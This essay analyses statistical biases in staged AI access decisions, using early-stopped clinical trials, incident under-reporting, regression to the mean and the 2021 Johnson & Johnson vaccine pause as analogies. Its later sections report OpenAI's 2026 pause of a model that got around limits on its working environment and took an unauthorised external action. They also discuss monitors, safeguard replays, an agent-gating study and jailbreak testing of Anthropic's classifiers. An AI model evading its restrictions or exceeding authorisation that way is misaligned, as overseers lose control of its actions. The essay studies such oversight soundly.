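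In their own letter, Korn, Freidlin and Mooney examined individual cancer trials. On one breast cancer question, the stopped trials had tested the drug after surgery, but two of the three completed trials had enrolled women whose cancer had already spread. The third completed trial also tested the drug after surgery, and its result agreed with those of the stopped trials. Korn and colleagues also cited a trial in cancer of the oesophagus that stopped after 90 patients, with three-year survival of 30% on the new treatment and zero on the old one, so a more precise estimate would hardly have been worth the delay.

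Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming conceded the most. They agreed that a trial stopped early for benefit tends to overestimate that benefit, and said researchers should correct their estimates more often. But they thought a modest, correctable error was a poor reason to keep patients on a clearly worse treatment.

Several of the critics earn money from such designs. Scott Berry is president of a company that designs adaptive trials, and Viele works there. Their financial interest doesn't affect the arithmetic, which anyone can check.

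### The reply and what is still in dispute

In their reply, Guyatt, Bassler and Montori noted that all four letters accepted that stopped trials overestimate effects, so the only remaining questions were by how much and what to do about it. They had also compared the stopped trials with all the trials on each question, including the stopped ones, as Goodman had earlier recommended, and found a ratio of 0.85. In the main comparison, cancer and blood-disease trials had a ratio of 0.75, so they seemed no less prone to overestimation than the rest.

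They also doubted that real trials behave like simulated ones, in which a small stopped trial contributes little to a combined estimate and later trials correct it. A striking early success can discourage anyone from running the later trials, and journals may be slower to publish disappointing ones.

The objection about selection is correct, but selection probably explains less of the 0.71 than the critics suggest. Early stopping removes the luckiest results from the group of completed trials only if those trials could have stopped early, and just 55 of the 424 reported having a stopping rule, though others may have had one without reporting it. The ratio of 0.85 has the opposite weakness, because it compares the stopped trials with a standard that includes them.

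A simulation avoids the problem of choosing a standard, because the researcher sets the true effect. In *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, Liu and Garrison (2022) simulated a million trials modelled on those Montori and colleagues collected. Liu and Garrison asked eight doctors and pharmacists how well new drugs usually work, and from their answers assumed that half have no effect, 39% cut risk by around 15%, a few do much better and 5% do harm. Each trial had one interim look with an O'Brien–Fleming threshold.

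About 5% of the simulated trials stopped early. Those trials typically reported a 55% reduction in risk when the true reduction was 39%, and the median overestimate was 15 percentage points. Successful trials of the same kind that ran to their planned end without an interim look overestimated by 5 points, and large trials that stopped early overestimated by 2. To keep the overestimate below 5 points, a trial needed about 250 events, whether or not it stopped early. Raising the threshold to a *z* of 4, well beyond what Haybittle–Peto requires, still left an overestimate of 11 points.

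The results depend on the assumed mix of drugs. With a more pessimistic mix, the median overestimate rose from 15 points to 24. The results still partly support both sides. Stopping early exaggerates effects, as Bassler and colleagues said, but mainly because stopped trials have few events, which fits Goodman's view that the problem is wider than stopping.

The two sides have since moved closer on combined evidence. In *Reflections on meta-analyses involving trials stopped early for benefit* (2013), Bassler, Montori and colleagues accepted that pooling trials with appropriate stopping rules overestimates the effect only trivially on average, except when a stopped trial was one of the first and few others followed. They still advise doctors to distrust a single stopped trial with few events. Scott Berry still thinks the 2010 paper is wrong and that the journal should never have published it.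 Viele is more sympathetic to people who worry about the trials that stopped halfway.

Nobody disputes that a single trial stopped early with few events probably exaggerates the effect. The disagreement is over whether to stop trials early less often or only to report their results differently. For access decisions, the exception made in 2013 seems the closer match, because a developer that widens access after a lucky stage is unlikely to repeat that stage.

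### Correcting the estimate

Statisticians can correct an estimate after a stop by working backwards. They look for the true effect that, under the trial's stopping rule, would on average have produced the estimate they observed. If θ̂ is the observed estimate and *b*(θ) the bias when the true effect is θ, the corrected estimate θ̃ is the solution of

θ̃ = θ̂ − *b*(θ̃).

The corrected estimate depends on whether *b* is the overall or the conditional bias. Asikanius and colleagues give a fictional cancer trial that stops at its first look, after 66% of the planned events. Its hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which patients in the two groups get worse or die, is 0.61 (a 39% benefit). Correcting for overall bias changes this to 0.62 (38%), while correcting for conditional bias changes it to 0.78 (22%).

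The conditional correction can overshoot badly. In the safeguard example, 170 harmful answers against 240 at the first look is a measured improvement of 0.7 points, just over the threshold. A poor safeguard that crossed the threshold through extraordinary luck should only just cross it, so the conditional correction turns this improvement into a deterioration of about a quarter of a point. That is an absurd best guess, because such a safeguard would so rarely cross at all. Asikanius and colleagues give this kind of reversal and the wide margins of error as reasons for not recommending conditional corrections as the default. Robertson and colleagues lean slightly the other way, because an estimate that is right on average over all possible trials is still usually wrong for the kind of trial that actually happened.

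A Bayesian estimate combines the data with a prior expectation of what is plausible. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* explains that estimates from small samples are pulled towards the prior expectation more strongly than those from large ones, which is useful because stopping early produces small samples. However, the estimate is only as good as the prior expectation, and a developer that is confident in its safeguard may choose one that favours the safeguard too much.

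Researchers rarely apply any of these corrections. Only 14 of the 143 trials in Montori and colleagues' collection reported one. A later survey, cited by Robertson and colleagues, found one in three of 46 trials that had planned looks and stopped early. A correction can change a result substantially. A trial of longer warfarin treatment after hip replacement stopped early when one of 184 patients on the longer treatment had had a blood-clot complication, compared with nine of 176 in the comparison group, a relative risk of 0.11. When Montori and colleagues corrected for the early stop, the relative risk rose to 0.29 and the p-value rose from 0.03 to 0.24.

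### Halted stages look too dangerous

Bassler and colleagues warned that estimates of harm are as prone to this bias as estimates of benefit. For example, in the 30,000-session stage that halts at eight incidents, a model at the tolerable rate of one serious incident in 10,000 sessions has three incidents on average. The chance of exactly eight is 0.81%, of nine 0.27% and of ten 0.08%. If the developer checks the count at the end of the stage, the stages that fail have an average of 8.4 incidents, nearly three times the true average.

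Halting as soon as the eighth incident occurs makes the exaggeration slightly worse. The count is then always eight, but it comes from fewer sessions, about 25,600 on average. The measured rate in the halted stages averages 3.2 times the true rate.

The exaggeration shrinks as the true rate rises. These figures again assume a check at the end:

| True rate per 10,000 sessions | Expected incidents | Average count in halted stages | Exaggeration |
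|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tolerable) | 3 | 8.4 | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 6 | 9.2 | 1.5 times |
| 3 | 9 | 10.6 | 1.2 times |
| 4 | 12 | 12.6 | 1.05 times |

A model with four times the tolerable rate reaches eight incidents without bad luck, so the rate measured in its halted stages is nearly accurate. The measured rate overstates the true rate most when the halt was a mistake. The developer can't tell from the count alone which row of the table applies, because eight or nine incidents are possible in every row. A fall in incidents after the halt won't show which row applies either, because the count would probably fall even if the developer changed nothing.

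### Widened stages look too safe

When a low count triggers the decision, the bias is reversed, and the observed incident rate tends to be too low. The 30,000-session stage can justify wider access only if it has no incidents, so every stage that passes shows a rate of zero, whatever the true rate. A model with a third of the tolerable rate passes far more often than one at the tolerable rate, but when both pass, both records show zero incidents.

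The bias is less extreme in the longer stage of 77,500 sessions, which passes with up to three incidents. A model at the tolerable rate would have 7.75 incidents on average. In the 5% of stages that pass, it averages 2.6, so the measured rate is a third of the true one. A model with a third of the tolerable rate would have 2.6 incidents on average and 1.8 when it passes, so its measured rate is also too low, but by much less.

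If stages pass only when they have no incidents, the count among passing stages is always zero. It therefore gives no further information about the rate, and a conditional correction cannot fix an estimate based on a clean record. The developer can still use the rule of three, which puts the upper bound at one incident in 10,000 sessions, and plan for a rate between zero and that bound.

This affects how the developer should interpret results from the next stage. Suppose a model with a third of the tolerable rate passes a stage with no serious incidents. If the developer then widens access to 300,000 sessions, it should expect ten. A developer that had taken the true rate to be zero might conclude that the new users are reckless or that the model has deteriorated, when neither user behavior nor the model has changed.

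Catalog of Bias' *Early Stopping Bias* notes that stopping a medical trial for futility or safety may also make a treatment look worse than it is. Even a trial that continues after narrowly missing its threshold for stopping can underestimate the effect, because it has probably had somewhat worse luck than a trial that stops. The MUSEC trial tested a cannabis extract for muscle stiffness in multiple sclerosis. At its interim analysis, *z* was 2.54, just short of the 2.80 needed to stop. At the end, 13.7 percentage points more patients had relief on the extract than on placebo. Robertson and colleagues calculate that correcting for conditional bias would raise this difference to between 17 and 19 points.

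### A biased estimate can support the right decision

Halting is correct when the true incident rate is above the tolerable rate, so an overestimate can still lead to the right decision. If a model's true rate is two incidents per 10,000 sessions, twice the tolerable rate, the stages that end in a halt show about three. The developer overestimates the rate by about half but is still right to halt. If half of all models had the tolerable rate and the other half had four times that rate, only about one halt in 80 would be a mistake.

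Stops for benefit are similar. In Liu and Garrison's simulation, nearly nine in ten of the trials that stopped early overestimated the benefit, but the drug was actually harmful in fewer than one in 100. *Interpretation of Clinical Trials That Stopped Early* (Viele, McGlothlin and Broglio, 2016) describes a trial of electric-field therapy for glioblastoma, a brain cancer, that stopped with a hazard ratio of 0.62. When the researchers included the data then available from all the patients, the ratio was 0.69, which is a smaller benefit but still a benefit.

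The size of the estimate matters when the next decision depends on it, as when a doctor must weigh a drug's benefit against its side effects. Stopping early also leaves less data on the side effects. Robertson and colleagues mention a trial of vitamin E in premature babies that stopped about halfway because the vitamin seemed to reduce bleeding in the skull. Researchers who later combined the evidence found that it also increased the risk of sepsis, which the trial had missed.

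A developer needs the size of the improvement to decide how far to widen access. Suppose the new safeguard crosses the threshold at the first look with the average measured improvement of 0.78 percentage points, which would cut the rate of harmful answers from 2.4% to 1.62%. The developer could then allow 48% more use and expect the total number of harmful answers to stay level. But if the true rate with the safeguard is 2.0%, the total would rise by 23%. To avoid this, the developer can use the interim result to decide whether to adopt the safeguard, then use only sessions from after that decision to work out how many users to add. Those sessions had no part in triggering the stop, so stopping early does not bias the estimate based on them.

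## What incident-driven data do to a stopping rule

The error rates calculated for the 30,000-session stage assume that the developer sees every serious incident, knows how many sessions produced them, and fixes in advance which sessions to count. Researchers running a trial can arrange most of this because they examine every patient on a schedule, but a developer depends largely on what users, partners and automatic monitors happen to report.

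The stage halts at the eighth serious incident. If incidents occur at the tolerable rate of one per 10,000 sessions, it halts 1.2% of the time, and if they occur at four times that rate, it halts 91% of the time. Each fault in the incident data changes one or both of these figures.

### Looks triggered by an incident

Most incident reviews are prompted by something going wrong, which breaks the guarantee of alpha spending. But such reviews do not affect the eight-incident boundary, because incidents are counted from the start of the stage regardless of who requests the review or when.

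A review called after an incident overstates the incident rate if the incident also determines which sessions are counted. Suppose a developer calculates the rate over the 3,000 sessions ending with the incident. At the tolerable rate, a block of 3,000 sessions chosen beforehand has 0.3 incidents on average. A block chosen because it ends with an incident has that incident plus the usual 0.3, or 1.3 on average. This is more than four times the tolerable rate, and every such review would make an acceptable model look dangerous.

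Changing the definition of a serious incident after seeing a new kind of harm can bias the count in the same way. If a model does something that nobody had listed as a serious incident, and the developer then searches the logs for that behaviour, the search is certain to find at least the case that prompted it. The developer should add the behaviour to the definition and count it only from the next session onwards. For harms already on the list, it can keep the original count and boundary, or use an e-process, which remains valid whenever the developer checks the data. If the first case is grave enough to justify a halt by itself, the developer need not wait for more.

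### Incidents without a count of sessions

Hardly anyone outside the companies knows how much use an incident count reflects. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of 487 records of failures and attacks involving AI agents, warns that its counts can't show how common such events are, partly because a single research site supplied the largest share of the records. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a raw count combines how readily people report incidents, how much they use the system, and how often a given amount of use does harm.

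One attempt to count conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it used a public database with two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The estimated number of harmful conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of the increase came from three entries that each summarised many cases, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. A company can therefore make its product appear far more harmful by publishing more about it.

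A developer can calculate an incident rate from its own session logs, but the length of a session may change. OpenAI notes that models able to work for hours or days have more opportunities to take unwanted actions. If sessions become twice as long and the rate of incidents per hour stays the same, a model that averaged three incidents in 30,000 sessions will average six, and its chance of a halt will rise from 1.2% to 26%. Whether that halt is a mistake depends on whether the developer meant to tolerate a rate per session or per hour of work. Before the stage begins, the developer should choose the unit that best tracks the opportunity for harm. California's records of self-driving cars come close to this, because they combine mandatory collision reports with the number of miles driven.

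### Under-reporting

Many serious events are never reported. In *Incidence of Guillain–Barré Syndrome Following COVID-19 Vaccination and SARS-CoV-2 Infection*, Correcher-Martínez, Viciedo-Mata and colleagues (2026) searched health records in Spain's Valencia region for this rare nerve disorder, which can follow vaccination, and found 69 cases within six weeks of a dose. The regional drug-safety centre had received reports of only 19, or 28%. The US vaccine reporting system has captured a larger share of cases for some conditions. Earlier studies cited in *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* (2020) found that it captured 47% of cases of one bowel disorder after rotavirus vaccination and 68% of cases of paralytic polio from the oral polio vaccine.

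Underreporting doesn't raise the rate of false halts above its limit, but it can leave the rule with almost no power to detect a dangerous model. If only a quarter of incidents are reported, a model at four times the tolerable rate averages 12 incidents in the stage but only three reports, so the developer halts it 1.2% of the time instead of 91%.

The rule for widening access fails too. A model at exactly the tolerable rate should have a 5% chance of finishing the stage with no reported incidents. If only a quarter of incidents are reported, that chance rises to 47%. Thirty thousand sessions without a report then rule out only rates above four in 10,000, the level the developer had called clearly unacceptable.

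A developer that knows what share of incidents is reported can lower the stopping boundary. If a quarter are reported, halting at the third report instead of the eighth incident would give a 4% chance of a false halt, but would catch a model at four times the tolerable rate only 58% of the time. At that share, 30,000 sessions provide only as much information as 7,500 with complete reporting. To make up the difference, the developer must detect more incidents or run the stage for 120,000 sessions.

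The share of incidents that get reported is also hard to estimate. If serious incidents occur at the tolerable rate, a reviewer who reads 1,000 random sessions has only about a 10% chance of finding one. The developer could instead stage incidents and count how many its monitors and partners report, although staged incidents may be easier to notice than real ones.

Reporting rates can also differ between the things being compared. In Valencia, the drug-safety centre received reports of about 61% of cases after the adenoviral vaccines (AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson) but only 16% of cases after the mRNA vaccines (Pfizer and Moderna). Health records show that the disorder was 2.8 times as common per dose after the adenoviral vaccines, but the reports alone would have made it seem 11 times as common. Doctors may have reported more readily because they already suspected those vaccines. A developer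 that compares a closely watched new model with an old one that gets little attention could overestimate the difference in the same way.

### What developers have to report

Legal duties could raise the share of incidents that developers record, but current duties cover few of the incidents that occur during an access stage. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the main duties. The EU's AI Act gives providers of high-risk systems between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm. California's SB 53 gives the largest developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York has adopted California's definition for a law that takes effect in 2027.

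Most of these reporting duties begin only after somebody has been harmed. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) finds only one trigger in the EU and California laws that clearly applies without confirmed harm, which covers models that deceive their developer to subvert its controls. A developer that counted only the incidents it had to report would leave out nearly all near misses, and its record would usually show no incidents. Outsiders would learn little from the reports, because neither the EU nor California requires anyone to publish them, as Mengesha and colleagues note.

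Most other countries have no such duty. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) looked for rules on serious incidents and recorded 27 provisions that require or recommend reporting and 78 confirmed absences. Even in the EU, where the duty for high-risk systems has applied since August 2026, most of the requirements around it won't apply until December 2027 or August 2028, according to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026). Developers of the most capable general-purpose models report to the EU's AI Office under a separate duty.

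Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, propose compulsory reporting for a narrow list of severe events and voluntary reporting for everything else. They worry that a broader duty would discourage cooperation or overwhelm regulators with poor reports. Their proposal is sensible for a regulator that wants early warning of new problems, but voluntary reports would be less useful than compulsory ones for a stopping rule, because the share of events that people choose to report can change from month to month. A developer therefore needs its own definition of a serious incident and its own logs, whatever the law requires.

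### Reporting surges after publicity

Publicity can quickly change the reporting share. In 2017, New Zealand moved 45,000 patients taking the antidepressant venlafaxine to a single generic version. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, tracked reports of side effects after the switch. There were about six a month before any press coverage, and 79 a month while the country's most-watched news programme was running stories about it. Reports then fell again. The researchers attributed the surge mainly to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect a medicine to harm them notice more symptoms and blame the medicine for them.

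Suppose a developer sets its tolerable rate from the number of reports it normally receives, and press coverage then doubles that number. A model at the tolerable rate would average six reported incidents in the stage instead of three, and the chance of a false halt would rise from 1.2% to about 26%. With a thirteenfold increase like New Zealand's, a halt would be practically certain. In both cases the rule would exceed its limit on false halts. An e-process would not help, because it also depends on a correct expected number of incidents.

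The best fix is to base the boundary on a source that publicity doesn't affect, such as an automatic monitor or a routine review of a fixed share of sessions. The developer can also check reports about an older, unchanged model. If those have doubled too, the new model probably didn't cause the increase. This check is imperfect. For a similar comparison, MacKrill and colleagues used side effects that the television stories had not mentioned, and reports of one of them, dizziness, also rose.

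A surge in reports can also consist of real incidents that had gone unreported. To check for this, the developer should sort reports by the date of the incident, not the date of the report. If many of the new reports describe well-documented incidents from before the publicity, the earlier count was too low, and the developer should not discount the surge.

The effect of public attention on incident counts may reverse over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) observes that public interest in AI inflates the count in one widely used incident database, while journalists may stop covering individual failures as they become routine.

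### Delayed discovery

Some incidents are recorded long after they happen. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that 75 incidents involving self-driving cars took an average of 170 days to enter the record.

Suppose a stage lasts four weeks and each serious incident takes two weeks to come to light. On the last day, the developer knows only about incidents from the first two weeks. A model at four times the tolerable rate averages six known incidents by then, so the chance that the developer has halted it is 26%, compared with 91% if incidents came to light immediately. A model at the tolerable rate has a 22% chance of having no known incidents, instead of 5%.

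The simplest fix is to wait two more weeks before deciding whether to widen access. While the stage is running, the developer can compare known incidents with only the sessions old enough for their incidents to have surfaced. By the last day, 15,000 sessions are old enough, and a tolerable model averages 1.5 incidents in them. A boundary of five known incidents would then give a 1.9% chance of a false halt and a 71% chance of catching a model with four times the tolerable incident rate.

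Abraham and colleagues apply this kind of correction to public incident data, and also adjust for exposure and media attention. They conclude that even the corrected figures can't establish the level of risk, and would rather have a panel of experts judge whether a type of incident is rare, spreading or under control. That may be the best anyone can do with news reports, but a developer with complete session logs has less excuse for relying on judgment.

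### The Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause

On 13 April 2021, the US health agencies CDC and FDA recommended pausing the use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine after learning of six people who had developed a rare and severe type of blood clot in the brain together with a low platelet count. More than 6.8 million doses had been given by the previous day (CDC and FDA, 2021).

Incidents triggered this look at the data, at a rate of less than one reported case per million doses. The agencies did not need a long series of cases because the combination of symptoms was so unusual. Similar cases had appeared in Europe after the AstraZeneca vaccine, which works in a similar way, but none had appeared after the mRNA vaccines. Doctors also needed to know quickly that they should not treat these patients with heparin, a common treatment for clots.

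*Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) describes how the pause ended. By 21 April, reviewers had confirmed 15 clotting cases, three of them fatal. According to models, resuming vaccination at half the earlier pace would prevent between 586 and 1,435 deaths from COVID-19 over six months and cause about 26 more clotting cases. On 23 April, the advisory committee voted 10 to 4 to resume for all adults, with a warning about clots that singled out women aged 18 to 49. The four who voted against wanted stronger language for those women.

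More cases followed. *Safety Monitoring of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* (Shay, Gee and colleagues, 2021) reports 17 by 25 April. The review during the pause uncovered three of these, which involved clots elsewhere in the body. *Use of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* (Oliver, Wallace and colleagues, 2022) later covered everyone who had received the vaccine by the end of August.

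| Doses given by | Doses (millions) | Known cases | Cases per million doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 April 2021 | 6.8 | 6 | 0.9 |
| 21 April | 8.0 | 15 | 1.9 |
| 31 August | 14.1 | 54 | 3.8 |

Of the 54 patients, 39 had received the vaccine before the pause. The agencies knew of six such patients when they paused vaccination and 15 when the committee voted. Part of the increase came from a wider definition, since the first six all had clots in the brain, and publicity probably helped doctors catch cases they would otherwise have missed. Even so, the committee based its decision on a rate about half the eventual one.

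The early cases were also misleading about who was at risk. In April, 13 of the 15 patients were women under 50, and no man had been affected since the vaccine's authorisation. By August, 17 of the 54 patients were men.

The complete count would probably not have changed the vote, because the expected benefit was much larger than the harm. In December the committee still thought the vaccine was better than none, but it unanimously recommended the mRNA vaccines instead, which were plentiful by then. A doubling of the rate could more easily change the decision for a developer whose expected benefit is closer to the harm. Six reports may be enough to halt access, but a decision to restore it has to allow for reports that have not yet arrived.

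The pause also reduced the share of people willing to take the vaccine from 49% to 19% within days. Users may likewise be slow to trust a model after access is restored.

### Regression to the mean

After a halt, the developer usually changes something, restores access and watches the incident count. The count will probably fall even if the change did nothing, because the halt was partly due to bad luck, which is unlikely to recur. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A model at the tolerable rate that is halted in the 30,000-session stage has had 8.4 incidents on average, and it averages three in the next stage.

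| True rate per 10,000 sessions | Fall in incidents at the next stage, with no fix | Chance that the next stage avoids a halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (tolerable) | 64% | 99% |
| 2 | 35% | 74% |
| 3 | 15% | 32% |
| 4 | 5% | 9% |

The second row is the worrying case, a model with twice the tolerable incident rate, which the developer was right to halt. If the developer restores the model with a useless fix, incidents still fall by about a third on average, and the next stage passes without another halt three times out of four. The boundary limits errors within a stage, but it doesn't limit errors in comparing a stage chosen for its bad record with the one after it.

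An accident record, whether bad or clean, is partly luck. Road engineers learned this from accident black spots, the places they choose for improvement because of a bad record. On Ontario's highways, 62 one-kilometre sections had seven accidents each in one year and averaged five the next. Nearly 13,000 other sections had no accidents in the first year but had about 5,000 in total in the second.

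Regression to the mean tends to be larger for rarer events. De Pauw, Daniels and colleagues studied intersections during a period when nobody had altered them, and estimated that regression to the mean alone reduced injury crashes by almost 9% and the most severe crashes by 37%. Serious incidents in an access stage are even rarer than severe crashes, so the effect there may be larger.

Ignoring the effect can make useless repairs look excellent. Elvik examined the evidence on black-spot programmes in *Evaluations of road accident blackspot treatment* (1997). According to *Redesigning Black Spots in Traffic*, studies that controlled for nothing reported falls of 50% to 90%, while those that allowed for regression to the mean, general trends and the movement of accidents to nearby roads found no statistically significant effect. The large falls were therefore mostly not due to the repairs,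 though the repairs may still have done some good.

The cleanest fix is a comparison group. The developer restores access with the new safeguard for a random half of the users and with the old one for the rest, so luck affects both halves equally. But few developers would want to give anyone a safeguard they have just judged inadequate.

De Pauw and colleagues instead recommend the empirical Bayes method, which combines the bad record with the average for similar cases. Suppose a developer's earlier stages averaged three incidents, and half of the variation between them was due to chance. After a stage with eight incidents, the best forecast for the next stage, if the developer fixes nothing, is 5.5, halfway between three and eight. So if the count falls to five after a change, the developer has almost no evidence that the change helped. But the method needs a record of many similar stages,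 which few developers have.

Regression to the mean may also have played a small part in the vaccine case. People who received the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after the pause had about half as many clotting cases per dose as those who received it before. But a warning had gone out in the meantime, and younger women could choose another vaccine, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to chance.

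### OpenAI's pause of July 2026

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI described a halt of its own. It had trained a model to work unsupervised for very long periods, and that spring the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. A limited group inside the company was using it under monitoring.

During that use, the model did things that OpenAI's tests before deployment had not revealed. Earlier models gave up when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way around the limits on its working environment to finish a task. In at least one case it took an action outside the company that its user had not authorised. Individual steps could look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the whole sequence.

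OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new evaluations to test later versions in the same situations. It trained the model to retain its instructions throughout long tasks. It built a monitor that tracks the whole task, not one action at a time, and can pause the work and alert the user. It also gave users a better view of what the model was doing.

OpenAI then tested the new safeguards on a small set of earlier cases in which the model had misbehaved, recreating each working environment and running the model again with the safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited internal access. When it published its account several weeks later, it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

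OpenAI concluded that a developer should release models gradually. It argued that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, because test conditions never quite match those of real use. A limited release lets the developer find new failures while it can still pause, and turn them into better tests before more people have access.

This is a convincing argument for finding unknown kinds of failure, and the episode supports it. But it doesn't show that the same sessions can measure how often failures occur after the repair. A developer that redesigns its safeguards around the failures it has seen needs new sessions to measure the result.

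Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, praised OpenAI for pausing and for publishing the details, but objected that the company had mostly improved its ability to catch a model that still tries to get around its restrictions. On this view, gradual release works only if the developer uses each failure to find the underlying cause. If the developer fixes only the symptoms, more capable models will eventually do something the monitors miss.

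The objection is somewhat too strong, because OpenAI's training on instructions was an attempt to change the model's behaviour and not only to contain it. But the objection does expose a problem with incident counts. A better monitor reduces the number of unwanted actions that succeed, even if the model attempts just as many. A developer that counts only successes will conclude that the model has become safer, when counting blocked attempts as well would show that it has not changed.

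### What a replay can show

OpenAI chose its replay cases because the model had misbehaved in them. Suppose the old safeguards caught half of all unwanted actions, more or less at random, and the replay uses only cases they missed. If the developer ran the old safeguards again on those cases, they would catch about half, up from none the first time. Part of any improvement in such a test is therefore regression to the mean.

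A model that misbehaved in a situation may not do so again when the situation is rerun. OpenAI acknowledges this in a footnote and attributes it to randomness and imperfect reconstruction of the environments. If a model has a 60% chance of misbehaving in a given situation, and the developer selects situations in which it did, a second run will show 40% fewer failures on average, even without a fix.

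The cases may also resemble the failures the engineers were looking at when they designed the safeguards. OpenAI does not say whether it kept any failures aside for the test. If it didn't, the replay shows that the new safeguards can handle known problems, which is necessary, but it gives little evidence that they can handle unfamiliar ones.

A replay of past failures is most informative when the safeguards fail again, because that is clear evidence against restoring access. Success is weaker evidence, because even if 20 replayed cases produced no serious miss, the true share of serious misses in such cases could still be as high as 14%. Replaying only failures also doesn't measure how often the safeguards interrupt legitimate work.

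OpenAI could have learned more by running the old and new safeguards on the same cases, several times each. It could also have added ordinary sessions and a few failures the engineers had never seen.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues went further in *AGENT-RISK* (October 2026) and checked a replay's predictions against live runs. They studied AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer while a second model scores the risk of each proposed action. They wanted to predict the effect of adding a rule, which they call a gate, that refuses actions above a certain score and lets the agent try something else.

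The team began with a log of 7,200 tasks that the agent had carried out with no gate. For each task, they worked out whether the new gate would have refused anything. If not, the outcome was already in the log. Otherwise, they had to find out what the agent would have done after the refusal. They had saved the state of the computer before every high-risk step, so they restored it at the first refusal and let the agent continue from there.

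They tested two gates this way and recorded their predictions before seeing the live results. Harm here means the agent broke a rule of the test environment.

| | First gate | Second gate |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in which the gate refuses an action | 14% | 41% |
| Harm rate, from the log alone | 24% to 35% | 10% to 45% |
| Harm rate, predicted with reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm rate, live | 28.8% | 16.5% |

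The team had decided beforehand to approve a gate only if they could be confident that harm was at most 25% and that the agent still completed enough of its tasks. The log alone was not enough to decide on either gate. With the reruns, they rejected the first and approved the second, and the live runs led to the same decisions. With the log already collected, the reruns took half as many calls to the agent as a live test large enough to decide.

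The main difference from OpenAI's replay is the choice of cases. Zhao, Xu and colleagues started from the whole log, including tasks where nothing went wrong, so they could estimate a rate, and they had live results to compare it with. But they used fairly small models in simple environments, where harm was common enough to measure in a few thousand tasks. If serious incidents occurred once in 10,000 sessions, a log of 7,200 sessions would have about an even chance of containing none.

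Two of their other results bear directly on OpenAI's case. When they replaced the agent with a new model, it reproduced none of 99 logged tasks, so they could not use the old log to draw conclusions about the new model. When they told the agent about the gate, it abandoned tasks more often than the replay had predicted. A replay is reliable only if nothing except the gate has changed and the agent does not know about the gate.

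OpenAI had retrained its model, and the new monitor could interrupt the work in ways the model might notice, so sessions from before these changes can't establish the incident rate of the system OpenAI put back into use. Only the sessions since then can, and OpenAI has not published how many there were.

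## Access decisions of 2026 and what was fixed in advance

If a developer publishes its thresholds before a stage begins, outsiders can check afterwards whether it kept to them. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI made several decisions about who could use their most capable models, mostly because those models had become very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. For each decision, we can ask what the evidence was, what threshold the company had published beforehand, who decided, and what would have reversed the decision.

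### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April through Project Glasswing, and extended it to about 150 more in June. By then, the first partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 software flaws of high or critical severity. The new partners came from over 15 countries, and many worked in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

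The number of flaws found measures the benefit of access, but the announcement gives no figure for the risk, which depends on how often a partner misuses the model or lets an outsider reach it. Even if none of 50 partners had such an incident, the true share of partners who would have one could still be nearly 6%, or about nine of the 150 newcomers. Anthropic's requirement that each newcomer first meet its security standards probably did more to limit the risk than the first partners' record could.

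Anthropic made the decision after several weeks of work with its partners, the security industry and the US government. It named no incident rate that had justified the expansion and none that would reverse it. It argued partly that defenders needed to prepare because it expected many rivals to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. That is a reasonable case for widening access early, but it grows stronger every week whatever happens during the stage, so a bad incident record would not weaken it.

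### The release and withdrawal of Fable 5

As of June 2, Anthropic required "highly robust safeguards" for general release and had not yet developed them. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

The two announcements are compatible. Anthropic designed Fable 5's safeguards to block the most dangerous cyber work altogether, so it could say that the Mythos-level capabilities were still not on general release. But the June 2 condition included no numerical threshold, and nobody outside the company could tell a week later whether Anthropic had met it or found a way to release the model without meeting it.

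Fable 5's main safeguards were classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block harmful requests or answers. Anthropic set them to block anything that did not look clearly safe, including many requests that were probably harmless. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company, the US and British governments and several private organisations spent thousands of hours before launch trying to defeat these safeguards, and none found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour.

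By the rule of three, 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak are compatible with a rate as high as one every 1,000 hours. At that rate, 1,000 people of similar skill who each tried for an hour a day after release would find about one a day. This is a pessimistic bound, because most of the public is less skilled than professional testers. Anthropic expected someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually, and relied on monitoring to catch its use.

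Anthropic withdrew access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after the launch. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on June 12, it had received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the models. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. A developer can limit a halt to one group of users, as O'Brien and colleagues recommend, only if it has already built a way to tell the groups apart.

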